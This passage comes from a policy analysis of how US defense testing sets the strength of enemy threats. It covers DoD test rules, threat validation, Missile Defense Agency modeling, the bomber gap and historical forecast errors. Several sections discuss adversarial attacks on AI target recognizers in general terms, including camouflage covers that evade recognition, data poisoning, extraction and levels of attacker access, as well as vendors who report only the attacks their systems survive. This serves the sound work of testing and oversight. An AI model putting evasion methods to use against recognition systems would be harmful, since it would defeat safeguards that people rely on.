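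The covers then go through verification, validation and accreditation. DoD Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires these steps for physical copies as well as computer models when their results stand in for live data. Verification establishes that a model matches its developer's description, which here means that the printed pattern matches the design file. Validation establishes how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. This differs from the intelligence validation of a VOLT report, which compares a document with other documents. Accreditation is the official decision that the results are acceptable for the intended use. The test agency makes that decision for operational tests, and the results don't count without it unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation grants a waiver.

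Validators can measure the surrogate jammer's output and compare it with intelligence on the real one. They can do the same for the cover's size, material, color and perhaps infrared reflectance. But the most important property is how often the cover hides a launcher from this recognizer. The contractor's covers hide 2 percent of launchers, and nobody knows whether the enemy's would hide 2 percent or 60. Under DoD's survivability manual, the test team must ask an intelligence organization to help set accreditation criteria, which gives the analysts another chance to supply a figure, if they have one.

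A careful test agency could accredit the covers only to show how the recognizer performs against these four patterns. That accreditation would be accurate, but the program needs to know how the recognizer performs against an enemy who designs its own patterns.

The 300 trials include only four patterns. Suppose a pattern defeats the recognizer if it hides more than 10 percent of launchers, and none of the four does. Even if the four were a random sample of the patterns the enemy could make, the calculation used earlier for 300 random scenes would only let the testers conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about 53 percent of possible patterns would defeat the recognizer. More trials with the same four patterns would not lower that limit. To lower it to 10 percent, the testers would need to try 29 random patterns and find that none defeats the recognizer. Even then, the enemy will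 choose its best pattern rather than pick one at random.

The attacker can't easily learn during the test either. If an engineer sees on the third day how to improve a cover, using the new version means changing the approved plan. Under DoD's testing instruction, the testers must consult the commander of the test agency, and for programs on the oversight list the Director must also agree. If the Director's people on site are unavailable, the test can go ahead and they are told afterward. These controls stop people who want the weapon to pass from making convenient changes, but they also slow an adaptive attacker. For cyber tests, DoD's survivability manual gives the test team freedom to explore. Teams attacking a recognizer could reasonably have the same freedom.

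By the time the evaluation reaches the milestone decision authority, its main finding is a miss rate of 2 percent under enemy countermeasures. Testers have to report limitations and departures from the plan, so the number of patterns and the contractor's six weeks may well appear in the document, but people are likely to repeat the 2 percent figure.

Every test simplifies the enemy, including a test with a 1-watt jammer. But because a jammer's power is measured in watts, an evaluator who later learns of a stronger one can calculate whether the old result still applies. Researchers also have units for attacks on image files, such as the largest change allowed to any pixel (8 steps of brightness out of 255, for example). These units make it possible to rank attackers, since anyone who may change a pixel by 16 steps can also change it by 8. But a launcher crew hangs a cover over a vehicle, which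 may change thousands of pixels by large amounts, and no accepted formula converts that cover into steps of brightness.

Cyber testing offers a compromise. The survivability manual requires each cyber test plan to state what access the attacker has at the start: none, virtual only, or both virtual and physical. Testers must try all three unless one does not apply to the system. A similar scale for recognizers might start with an attacker who has no recognizer to practice on, then one who can submit images and see the answers, then one who has the complete model. These levels are categories rather than units, but two programs that used them could at least compare results.

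### The threat specialists' year

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) and DIA have run a joint office, the Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA), since 2000. Its DIA analysts, engineers and modelers lead the checks on threat surrogates and help testers obtain foreign weapons. They also keep a database covering more than 2,000 threat representations, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment, and about 3,380 threats.

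DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity* reports that TETRA managed 130 intelligence analysis projects in fiscal year 2025 and supported 14 threat validation efforts, including work for the F-35 fighter, the B-21 bomber and the Next Generation Jammer. TETRA completed 10 radio-frequency and 10 infrared or optical threat models, and more than 50 detailed models that can respond to what the American system does. It also listed the top 50 priorities for foreign equipment in fiscal 2026. Most of this work concerns radars, missiles and jammers, which engineers have decades of practice specifying.

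Much of TETRA's work on AI concerned enemy weapons that use AI. Its staff studied 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare and wrote 19 reports, which they combined into a compendium for testers and intelligence agencies. The reports support, among other things, models of enemy jammers and radars that learn, test environments that adapt, and guidance for testing AI-enabled systems.

An enemy jammer that learns can endanger an ordinary radar that uses no machine learning. An enemy may also be able to attack American AI without using any AI in the field, for example with a printed cover. An analyst could know a great deal about adaptive jammers and not know how to hide a launcher from a recognizer. Some of the 38 projects may help with both problems, because methods for testing AI-enabled systems also apply to American systems, but the number shouldn't be read as 38 studies of attacks on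 American AI.

TETRA came closer when it reviewed the classified VOLT report for a program on the oversight list, to update it for evolving cyber threats and address vulnerabilities introduced by AI, 5G and cloud computing. But DOT&E presents the review as cybersecurity work, and an enemy can put a cover over a launcher without breaking into a network.

The closest case to a physical attack on an American autonomous system involved the Army's Autonomous Transport System-Vehicle, which uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. TETRA worked with the Center for Countermeasures, which found that it could imitate enemy lasers that degrade the lidar in upcoming tests. This would be a useful test for a self-driving vehicle, but the laser attacks the sensor rather than the model that interprets its data. Like a jammer, a laser can also be reproduced on a test range from the measurements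 in a threat report, in this case its power, wavelength and pulse length.

TETRA also runs boards for radio-frequency and infrared threats, where people from intelligence, testing, industry and universities review the threats and plan models of them. In fiscal 2025 it was still developing the first versions of its space and AI boards. If the AI board agreed on a scale for attacks on recognizers, that would remove much of the difficulty described above. But judging by the rest of that year's work, the board could end up dealing mainly with enemy weapons that use AI.

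### How strong does the attacker have to be?

The broadest requirement for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons comes from Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023), which calls for testing and other measures that provide sufficient confidence that the weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." The 2012 version required measures that would "ensure" that the weapons worked "against adaptive adversaries," with no mention of countermeasures. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. It is, although no amount of testing could have ensured that a weapon would work against an enemy who adapts.

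The new wording about countermeasures helps by making clear that the enemy will be working against this particular weapon, but it also gives a program grounds to leave out an attack as impracticable. "Adaptive" describes the enemy's behavior without specifying its skill, so someone has to judge what is practicable for that enemy. Thirty days of work on a captured recognizer, for example, may be easy for one army and impossible for another. Intelligence analysts have to make that judgment, at least until the program learns that one of its drones is missing and may have been captured.

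Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, on testing AI-enabled weapons, is more specific about kinds of attack. It requires survivability and lethality testing to include evasion, data poisoning, extraction, interrogation and "counter-AI techniques." The glossary defines interrogation as querying an AI system to obtain information or responses, but doesn't define counter-AI techniques. The manual also doesn't set the attacker's knowledge, access, resources or time. A test plan would include evasion whether one engineer ran a free attack program for an afternoon or ten engineers worked on the trained model for a month.

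The month-long attack is at least feasible, because the program manager has to give the test team the trained models and the relevant training data. Contracts are also meant to secure access to the models' architecture and internal numbers. Testers could therefore stage an attack by an enemy who knows everything about the recognizer, but the manual leaves open whether the enemy in the test may use that knowledge.

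It also leaves open where the attacker's strength should come from. The VOLT report does not appear in it, and its list of references contains no rule on acquisition intelligence. The one intelligence official with a role is an under secretary, who oversees intelligence support and advises the Director. The connection comes from other documents that testers must follow, chiefly DoD's testing instruction, which requires them to use the latest intelligence. (That instruction refers to the AI manual as 5000.97, a number under which it was not issued, so finding it takes some care.)

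DoD's survivability manual, 5000.99, comes closest to naming a source. It directs operational testers to represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action." This is sensible for a missile battery but awkward for attacks on AI, because an attack that a laboratory invented last month may be the most dangerous one available, and no analyst will have validated it yet. In the manual's table of weak points for risk assessments, the AI entry only advises considering adversarial attacks, such as data poisoning, and the possibility of altered analytics. It gives no parameters comparable to a jammer's power and frequency.

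The general instruction isn't much clearer. Its definition of non-kinetic threats covers cyberattack, electromagnetic weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Elsewhere the instruction adds "AI-based threats," which most naturally means enemy weapons that use AI.

The rules make intelligence the general source for the enemy's strength, and the master plan has to cite the VOLT report. But none of the three manuals, nor the instruction above them, sets a minimum strength for an attack on AI. A tester who wants a demanding attack can still find support for it. DoD's survivability manual allows risk assessments to use families of threats when details of a specific system are missing, and the testing instruction counts "critical and stressing conditions" as operationally relevant. A program that is short of money can find equally good support for testing with free software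 for an afternoon.

Some kinds of AI have even less guidance. The Department of Defense AI manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the recognizer does. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error toward a reward), generative AI, or other advanced types, but is to be extended to them once test procedures mature. For now, it doesn't cover a drone that learned evasive maneuvers by trial and error in a simulator, or one that uses a language model to interpret orders.

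Such a drone would still need operational testing under the general instruction, and if it is an autonomous weapon it would still have to cope with adaptive adversaries. But the explicit list of attacks would not apply to it, even though an enemy would have good reason to try them. The manual's scope isn't entirely consistent, because it excludes generative AI but requires test plans to account for hallucinations, a generative AI fault that its glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content.

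### Fewer people to question the threat list

Because the rules fix so little, much depends on who reviews the plan. For programs on the oversight list, the Director's office can reject a master plan or test plan in which the enemy is too weak. For other programs, the milestone decision authority approves the master plan. An official who wants to keep the program on schedule would then decide whether 4 patterns are enough or the testers need 29.

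Hegseth's 2025 memo left the Director's office with 46 positions for the 173 programs on that year's list. That is nearly four programs per person, even if everyone, including the senior leader, reviewed them. Final test plans may arrive as late as 30 days before a test. In that time, a reviewer of the drone's plan should find out who designed the covers, which version of the recognizer the designers had, and how many patterns they discarded. A reviewer left covering an unfamiliar kind of weapon can check a jammer's power against the VOLT report, but has no comparable figure to look up for a printed cover.

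TETRA's analysts come from DIA, so the limit on the Director's office may not affect them directly. But they depend on the office's action officers, who follow individual programs, to use their work. According to DOT&E, the analysts gave those officers more than 75 briefings on cyber threats alone in fiscal 2025. With fewer officers, there is less time to turn each briefing into a change in a test plan.

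The rules seem to have changed less than the office that enforces them. The Defense Acquisition University's log dates the instruction on operational testing to December 9, 2024, the day the three manuals also took effect. In July 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still called for updated definitions in the directive on autonomous weapons, which suggests that no new version had appeared by then. Some revision seems hard to avoid, because DoD's 2024 master plan manual requires major programs to include requirements from the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which the Pentagon has since replaced. Whoever rewrites the manual could add starting conditions for attacks on AI, modeled on the ones that cyber testers already use.

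## What happens when the developer defines the enemy?

For most weapons, one organization describes the enemy and another builds the weapon. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the network of radars, interceptors and command links meant to shoot down ballistic missiles, did much of both jobs itself. GAO examined the arrangement in 2019 and found that the agency chose which enemy missiles to design against, then chose the cases that would show whether the design worked.

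### How the agency drew its threat space

The Defense Department set up the agency in 2002 and let it postpone or skip many of the usual acquisition rules so it could field a limited defense quickly and improve it as enemy missiles changed. Intelligence officials ended up with less insight into missile defense than into any other major weapon program, according to GAO.

The agency's engineers used intelligence assessments of foreign missiles to build threat models, which are computer representations of a missile's path and how it looks to sensors. They then selected a set of models and combined the missiles' capabilities into ranges, which the agency called the "parametric threat space." Each radar or interceptor program received part of this space as a design requirement, along with particular threat models to use in simulations. Commanders and testers took part only toward the end of development,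 when the agency chose models for the tests.

The underlying data came from intelligence, but the agency decided which missiles to include and where each range ended. In most major programs, intelligence analysts help make such decisions, but intelligence officials told GAO that they could not see the agency's threat space, parameters or test cases.

Where the developer sets those limits can decide the test result. Suppose enemy missiles arrive at 3 to 6 kilometers per second and release between 0 and 10 decoys, with every combination equally likely. An interceptor can handle speeds up to 5 kilometers per second and up to 4 decoys. If the developer ends the threat space at exactly those limits, the interceptor will get a perfect score. Against the full range, it works in 2/3 × 5/11 of cases, or about 30 percent. An enemy who knew the interceptor's limits would always send missiles too fast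 for it, with ten decoys each.

The agency's threat models also go into the weapon itself, in the software that picks out the warhead from the decoys and debris around it. Suppose the engineers assume that an enemy decoy cools faster than it does. The software then rejects objects that cool quickly, and a simulation using the same model shows it working perfectly, so nobody discovers the mistake until the interceptor is used against a decoy that someone else designed.

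### Old assessments and unvalidated models

In 2019 the agency was still waiting for updated threat modules on six countries, which it had requested in 2016 and 2017. In the meantime, it based design decisions for some parts of the system on assessments written between 2014 and 2016. Foreign missile testing had grown quickly during those years, and GAO warned that the resulting weapons could have performance gaps.

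Both sides contributed to the delay. The intelligence agencies were short of staff and could take more than a year to produce a detailed document on a single missile. But the Missile Defense Agency sent its requests in two streams, one for countries and one for missiles (119 of them in 2018), and never ranked the two together. Many of the same experts worked on both, and they answered requests in order of arrival. The experts also wanted the Missile Defense Agency to ask only for what it needed. Its engineers reasonably replied that they often couldn't tell in advance which details of an unfamiliar missile would matter.

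The threat models were a longer-standing problem. Department policy made DIA responsible for validating them, but DIA had validated none of the models that the agency had built since 2004. The agency checked its models internally, but GAO did not accept this as a substitute. In September 2018 the agency told intelligence officials that they could trace every target, model and test back to intelligence data. A month earlier, an Army memorandum had reported that the independent testers could certify only some of the threat models in a recent ground test. The testers were able to trace the models in other ground tests. The agency's director wrote in April 2018 that its culture tolerated insufficiently vetted models.

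### What each side said

The Missile Defense Agency had practical reasons for building its own models. Its simulations needed far more detail than intelligence analysts normally use, and the analysts' models mostly didn't work with its software. Representatives of the committee that coordinates missile intelligence had told the agency they lacked the staff to produce so many detailed models. Agency officials said they could meet the agency's schedule but the intelligence agencies could not. They also thought DIA could validate the models only if its people sat beside the modelers, which they considered impractical.

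In 2018 the agency also told GAO that the intelligence agencies should promptly supply the best information they had and leave the design parameters to the developer. It did not want its choices to require their agreement. An interceptor may face missiles that no one has built yet, so its designers have to look beyond what analysts have observed.

Intelligence officials accepted that last point. They rejected agency officials' suggestion that they lacked expertise in the limits of what an enemy missile could do, because they believed they excelled at this kind of analysis. They also worried about the engineering judgments in the models. When an assessment leaves something uncertain, a modeler still has to enter a number, and the simulation does not show how doubtful that number was. Intelligence officials warned that such choices could make the defense look good or bad for reasons unrelated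 to the enemy. JASON, a panel of outside experts, had concluded in 2010 that planning for new threats required the kind of cooperation involved in seating analysts beside modelers.

The agency's arguments about staffing and speed were sound, but its need to explore unobserved threats is a weak argument for keeping analysts out. A developer can add an imaginary missile to the threat space with analysts watching. They would have little reason to object to that, and an outsider is most useful when the developer wants to leave a missile out.

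According to GAO, the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center that supported the agency's threat modeling, said in 2008 that acquisition influences can pressure modelers to tailor enemy missiles to the defense that is currently feasible. This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer who knows that the interceptor can handle four decoys may sincerely find an enemy with ten far-fetched.

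GAO's public report does not show that anyone weakened a missile to help a design, and the details that might settle the question are classified. GAO did point to a similar case from 2017, in which the agency set requirements for three new projects without having military commanders validate them. As a result, it made design choices that put its own needs and preferences ahead of the commanders'.

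### Three closed recommendations and a remaining lag

GAO recommended that the agency rank its requests for threat assessments and give intelligence officials insight into the threat space and test cases, and that the Defense Department create a process for validating the models. The department agreed to all three recommendations, and GAO now lists them as implemented. The agency and the intelligence agencies meet every quarter to compare priorities. They worked together on the threat space for the Next Generation Interceptor, which is meant to strengthen US homeland defense. In May 2022 they signed a memorandum that created a permanent Joint Threat Modeling Program. In September 2024 the Pentagon's acquisition chief required the agency to give intelligence officials the information they need to monitor threats to the new interceptor.

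These are real changes, especially the joint modeling, which brings in the analysts before the engineers have finished. But GAO closed the third recommendation because a process existed, and its explanation doesn't give the number of models DIA has validated. A separate GAO review, reported by ExecutiveGov, found that the Missile Defense Agency still had work to do on the new interceptor's threat requirements and on making its simulations representative. A 2022 Defense Department review had already asked for both, and the agency's limited response suggests some resistance.

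The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has reported since fiscal year 2021 that enemies develop missiles faster than the agency develops targets and threat models to represent them. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E found that independent testers had accredited more than 90 percent of the models of American radars and other parts of the system used in ground tests. They had not accredited the newer threat models, and developing a threat model could still take several years. The simulations therefore represented the American side much better than the enemy.

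DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, which covers fiscal 2025, reports some progress on accreditation but repeats the warning about speed. In fiscal 2024 the agency withdrew money from a simulation of the whole system, and it has not restored the money, although DOT&E considers such a simulation necessary for a full assessment. The agency also often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability instead of making them operationally realistic. DOT&E accordingly concludes only that the homeland defense can defend against a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures.

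The developer's old argument that the range of threats should extend beyond the missiles on file was right, and one of DOT&E's recommendations supports it. DOT&E wants more parametric threats, which let testers vary an enemy missile's features quickly and methodically without waiting for intelligence on each version.

### When a service gains from a stronger enemy

By contrast, a military service asking for money has an incentive to overstate the threat. In the mid-1950s the US Air Force argued that the United States needed more B-52 heavy bombers to catch up with the Soviet Union. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the bomber gap.

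Much of the alarm came from Soviet air displays in 1955. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison jet bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, which by normal planning rules implied a fleet of up to 40. Arms Control Wonk (2012) gives a different version, in which ten bombers of two types passed six times and observers counted 60. In both versions, analysts then estimated a production rate from the inflated count.

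The official forecast, CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (March 1956), credited the Soviets with about 40 Bisons and 35 of the propeller-driven Bears as of that January. It projected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959, an increase of about 15 bombers a month for three and a half years. Intelligence chiefs from the Army, Navy, Air Force and State Department concurred.

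The analysts wrote that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the planned size of the Soviet force with satisfactory confidence, and had relied partly on judgments about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They thought the Soviets would probably build this force but could not say so "with confidence."

John Eisenhower, the president's son and then a White House aide, compared the next two annual forecasts in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The table sets the figures for 1959 beside the 1956 forecast, an earlier one that CIA mentions in its history, and Garthoff's later count in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

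| Forecast made in | Soviet heavy bombers expected in 1959 |
|---|---|
| 1954 | About 100 (jets only) |
| 1956 | 700 |
| 1957 | 250–450, including tankers |
| 1958 | 100–150, including tankers |
| Later count | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |

The 1956 forecast was more than four times the largest bomber force the Soviets ever fielded. The forecast made before the air shows was much closer, since the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all.

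By 1957 the services no longer agreed on the figures. The Air Force, which itself flew bombers, had the highest estimate. According to a footnote to that year's figures, it wanted them to cover only bombers, which would have made the total force larger once tankers were added. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the figures were too high, and the Navy preferred the lowest number in the range.

Garthoff attributes the gap to poor information, mistaken assumptions about what the Soviets needed, and a general habit of preparing for the worst plausible case, rather than to invention by the Air Force. He also lists errors that self-interest alone doesn't explain. American intelligence underestimated Soviet medium bombers in the same period and Soviet ground forces a few years earlier, and most such errors began with the military services. The Air Force's interest in a high estimate may have mattered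 mainly because it gave the service little reason to doubt one.

People with other sources and other interests corrected the Air Force's projections. CIA had at first accepted them because it had little evidence of its own. It later studied the Soviet factories in detail and obtained photographs from U-2 spy planes. The U-2 flights of July 1956 covered nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, according to C&E Museum's *Metz, France*. With that evidence, the White House could refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52s. The public argument lasted longer because officials could not reveal where the new figures came from. Senator Stuart Symington, who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings in 1956 that presented a very bleak picture.

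### Too weak, or too strong in the wrong place

A developer's bias narrows the range of enemies that a weapon is tested against, and it tends to exclude the ones the weapon can't handle. A good score may therefore reflect the choice of enemies more than the quality of the weapon.

A service's bias can make tests misleading because it usually exaggerates the enemy in one respect. A weapon that beats the exaggerated threat would also beat a smaller threat of the same kind, but it might fail against a different kind. The 1956 analysts expected the Soviets to rely chiefly on aircraft through 1959, although they mentioned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles, which it had decided to do by the late 1950s. A defense able to stop 700 bombers would have been far stronger than necessary against bombers and useless against a missile. Exaggeration also wastes money, and it can get a useful weapon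 rejected for failing against an enemy that doesn't exist.

The same program can overstate the enemy in one respect and understate it in another. Suppose the service buying the target-recognizing drone wants twice as many of them. It claims the enemy has 2,000 mobile launchers, when the true number is 700. Once it has the money, it wants the drone to pass, so it covers the launchers in the test with ordinary netting. The assumed enemy now has too many launchers and too little skill at hiding them, and neither error makes up for the other.

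The most effective check on a developer's bias is an outsider who can withhold something the developer needs. In December 2024 the Director disapproved the Missile Defense Agency's master test plan because it lacked resources for future flight tests. The agency has since received the money to replace a major test ship, which removed one of the main objections. In November 2023 the Army ran a three-day simulated air battle to assess a new radar for its Patriot missile defenses. The approved plan required accredited simulations, but the Army used unaccredited ones, and DOT&E ruled the assessment inadequate.

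Reviewers can also catch omissions earlier. According to DOT&E, in fiscal 2025 the joint office of threat specialists from DOT&E and DIA reviewed the missile defense system's VOLT report and identified emerging threats for it.

Combat is the hardest check for a developer to influence, because the enemy chooses how to attack. In fiscal 2025 the Missile Defense Agency analyzed how its systems had performed in real attacks, and DOT&E says the work identified features to add to the test program. But evaluators don't always get such evidence. DOT&E doesn't have access to the Army's data on how well Patriot batteries have defended Ukraine against Russian attacks.

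The bomber gap suggests that an independent agency can do little to counter a service's bias without independent information. The CIA was a separate organization in 1956 and still concurred in the forecast of 700 bombers. To disagree effectively, it needed its own photographs and a White House willing to turn down the purchase.

### Vendors that bring their own attacks

A company that sells the drone's recognizer may also supply the tests of how well the recognizer resists attack. Its position resembles the Missile Defense Agency's, but it has an even better argument for testing against attacks that the intelligence doesn't describe, because it can try a newly published attack within days, long before an analyst could establish whether a foreign army uses it. The Defense Department would be foolish to refuse such tests.

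Using one threat model for both design and testing creates almost the same danger for image recognizers. A vendor can make a recognizer more robust by generating images of disguised launchers with an attack program and adding them to the training data. If it then tests the recognizer with the same program, a good score mainly shows that the training worked. An enemy with a different method may still fool the recognizer. NIST describes a similar weakness in research, where published defenses later failed against stronger attackers, even though no weapon contract depended on the results. This record makes the risk credible for vendors, but it can't show how many of them test this way.

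A vendor can also choose which attacks to report. Suppose it tries 50, and 5 defeat the recognizer. If it leaves those 5 out because it considers them unrealistic, the buyer sees that the recognizer withstood 45 attacks out of 45. The vendor could be right about all five, but people who study the enemy should make that judgment. The vendor should have to list every attack it tried, explain why it set any aside, and state which ones it used in training.

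Testers asked for the missile models to be traced back to intelligence. That won't work as well for attacks here, because a newly devised attack may have no foreign counterpart to compare it with. Requiring one would exclude some of the most useful attacks.

The buyer can rely more on testers who bring their own attacks. Department rules already entitle the test team to the trained model, so it can prepare attacks that the vendor hasn't seen and save some for the next version. A team that only reruns the vendor's attacks would be in the same position as CIA before the U-2 flights, when it was checking a number with the information that produced it.

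Some vendors will have the Air Force's incentive instead. A company that sells protection against counter-AI benefits when the enemy looks frightening, and it can easily make it look that way by giving its own engineers the complete recognizer and a month to break it. Even if the demonstration is honest, the buyer still needs to ask how a foreign army would get the recognizer before paying for the protection.

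## How accurate have forecasts of enemy weapons and countermeasures been?

Forecasters have often known years ahead which weapons an enemy would have. They have been worse at judging how well those weapons would work, how the enemy would use them, and how fast it would change its methods. The evidence consists of some well-known cases and a few studies that score many forecasts at once. The cases help explain how errors arise but not how common they are, because people mostly remember the forecasts that went wrong.

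For a weapon test, the direction of a forecast error matters as much as its size. If the real enemy is weaker than the test assumed, the result still holds. It may not hold if the enemy has a capability that analysts missed, underrated, or expected to appear years later.

### The MiG-25, a fighter that analysts overrated

For about ten years, many Western officials feared the MiG-25, a Soviet jet that NATO called the Foxbat. They thought it was a titanium fighter that could fly at three times the speed of sound and outmaneuver any NATO aircraft. Robert Seamans, the Secretary of the Air Force, called it "probably the best interceptor in production in the world today," according to MiGFlug's *MiG-25 Foxbat*.

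In September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, flew a MiG-25 to Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. American experts studied the plane for three weeks and concluded that it was "in many respects, a clinker," in the words of Time's *Bonanza or Bust?* (1976). The airframe was mostly steel, the engines suited short dashes, and the radar was powerful but crude, according to 19FortyFive's *A Russian Pilot Defected with Mach 2.83 MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter*. The Soviets had designed the plane about 15 years earlier to shoot down the B-70, a supersonic American bomber that never entered service.

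The plane really was fast, and Soviet pilots had shown this publicly by setting records. But analysts drew the wrong conclusions from its other features. They took its large wings as a sign that it could turn tightly, when it needed them to lift a very heavy airframe. The Soviets had built the airframe largely of steel because, as HistoryNet notes, they were short of titanium technology. Seamans was more accurate than the legend when he called the plane an interceptor, and it was a good one. HistoryNet credits it with keeping the American SR-71 spy plane out of Soviet airspace for several years.

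MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets, says the Foxbat made the American F-15 fighter heavier and more expensive than planned. The Air Force had other reasons to want a better fighter. A plane built to beat the imagined Foxbat could also beat the real one, so the main cost of overrating the enemy was money, as it was with the bomber gap.

### The missiles Israel underrated in 1973

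Israel made the opposite error before the war of October 1973. After the quick victory of 1967, Israeli commanders expected aircraft to support the army almost at will, and tanks to break through infantry without much help. Soviet-supplied missiles disrupted both plans. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in under three weeks, many in the first few days. In the Sinai, Egyptian infantry with Sagger antitank missiles and rocket-propelled grenades stopped Israeli tanks that attacked without infantry or artillery support.

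Neither the Sagger nor the SA-6, the most troublesome of the antiaircraft missiles, was a secret. The Soviet army had paraded the SA-6 in Moscow in 1967, and the Sagger had been in service for about ten years.

Israel lacked technical detail on the SA-6. Its American-made warning receivers and jammers were poorly matched to the radar signals that guided the missile, so pilots often had little warning and no effective jamming. Any list of enemy weapons would have included the SA-6, but a tester would have needed more than the list to build a useful copy of its radar.

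Israel's technical data on the Sagger were about right, but Israel underestimated how the Egyptians would use it. A soldier steered the missile with a joystick, through a wire that unspooled behind it. It flew at roughly 120 meters per second, so a shot at 3 kilometers took about 25 seconds, and an alert tank crew had a fair chance against a single missile. But Egypt issued Saggers in large numbers and put the operators in prepared positions, so Israeli tanks faced many missiles at once. Israeli crews learned within days to watch for a launch, move unpredictably, and fire at the operator, who had to keep steering. Historians still disagree about how many tanks the Sagger destroyed, and some credit enemy tank guns with most of the losses.

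A threat assessment that correctly identified the missile and its range could therefore still have set too low a limit on what the enemy could do, if it was wrong about the number of missiles or the tactics.

### The 15-year forecast of long-range missiles

In November 1995 the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of forecast. Their main judgment, in CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), was that no country outside the major declared nuclear powers would develop or acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten the contiguous 48 states or Canada within that time. They estimated that North Korea's Taepo Dong 2, then in development, would have a range of 4,000 to 6,000 kilometers. It could therefore reach parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands, but the main judgment didn't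 cover those two states.

GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) objected that the analysts had worded this judgment as a certainty, although they admitted to "substantial uncertainties" in the same document. They had also not labeled their critical assumptions as such, and had presented most of them as judgments based on evidence. For example, they had assumed that no country would sell an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers, and that any country building one would need about five years of flight tests. They had not worked out what would follow if such an assumption failed. A panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, also criticized the estimate but upheld its conclusion, according to the Arms Control Association.

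In July 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, gave a much more alarming forecast. Its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998) concluded that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. It added that the United States might not know of the decision for several of those years.

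The commission filled the gaps in the evidence differently from the 1995 analysts. The commissioners said that foreign assistance, which the analysts had called a wild card, was a fact. They also assumed that a new missile power would accept weapons less accurate, reliable and safe than American ones, and could therefore build them sooner. They considered threats to all 50 states and allowed for a lighter version of the Taepo Dong 2 that might fly 10,000 kilometers. GAO had pointed out that the 1995 analysts gave no payload weight for that missile. The omission mattered because the agencies themselves estimated that one country could make an existing missile fly 90 percent farther by cutting its payload by 70 percent.

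On August 31, 1998, six weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong 1, a smaller missile, with a third stage meant to put a satellite in orbit. The attempt failed. American analysts had expected a test of the missile, but in December Robert Walpole, the intelligence officer responsible for such estimates, said they had not predicted the third stage. This was an important capability to miss, because an extra stage can carry a small payload much farther.

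The main judgment of 1995 nevertheless held until its deadline in November 2010. North Korea flew the Taepo Dong 2 unsuccessfully in 2006 and 2009, and first flew an ICBM in July 2017. That was 19 years after the commission's warning, which the Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* calls "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise." The commission can be defended on the grounds that its five years ran from a North Korean decision whose date outsiders don't know, but a forecast with a hidden starting date is almost impossible to refute. The commissioners had written that North Korea and Iran were already pursuing missiles that could threaten US territory, so readers could reasonably assume that the five years had begun.

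The estimate was less accurate about rockets that launch satellites, which use much of the same technology as ballistic missiles. Its analysts thought that almost all of the countries then seeking nuclear weapons were unlikely to be able to develop such a rocket by 2010, even with substantial foreign help. North Korea tried to launch a satellite less than three years after the estimate, and Iran put one into orbit in 2009. The forecast wasn't strictly false, because it said "almost all", but the capability came earlier than it suggested.

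In 1999 the agencies began to describe what enemies could do over the next 15 years as well as what they were most likely to do, as the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Threat to U.S. ‘Serious,’ Report Warns* noted. Some analysts objected that emphasizing what enemies "could" do made implausible missiles seem too credible, according to the Carnegie Endowment (1999). The new estimate, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, forecast that by 2015 the United States would most likely face an ICBM threat from North Korea, probably one from Iran, and possibly one from Iraq. None of the three had flown an ICBM by then. In a later edition of *Foreign Missile Developments*, one agency dissented and correctly judged an Iranian ICBM unlikely before 2015.

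### Excalibur and the Russian jammers

The Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers to its target with signals from GPS satellites. These signals are very weak at ground level, so a modest transmitter can drown them out. In 2014 the Army tested a new version, the Excalibur 1b, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DOT&E (2014) judged it effective and put its reliability at 97 percent, against a requirement of 90. In Ukraine, the share of Excalibur shells that hit their targets reportedly fell from 55 percent in January 2023 to 6 percent that August, which raised the number of shells needed per hit from about two to about 17.

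The figures come from confidential Ukrainian reports. The Kyiv Post, citing The New York Times, said the reports covered nearly 3,000 shells fired on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The Washington Post, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, reported a success rate below 10 percent before Ukraine stopped using the shell. The New York Times and The Washington Post seem to have drawn on the same Ukrainian research, so they don't independently confirm each other.

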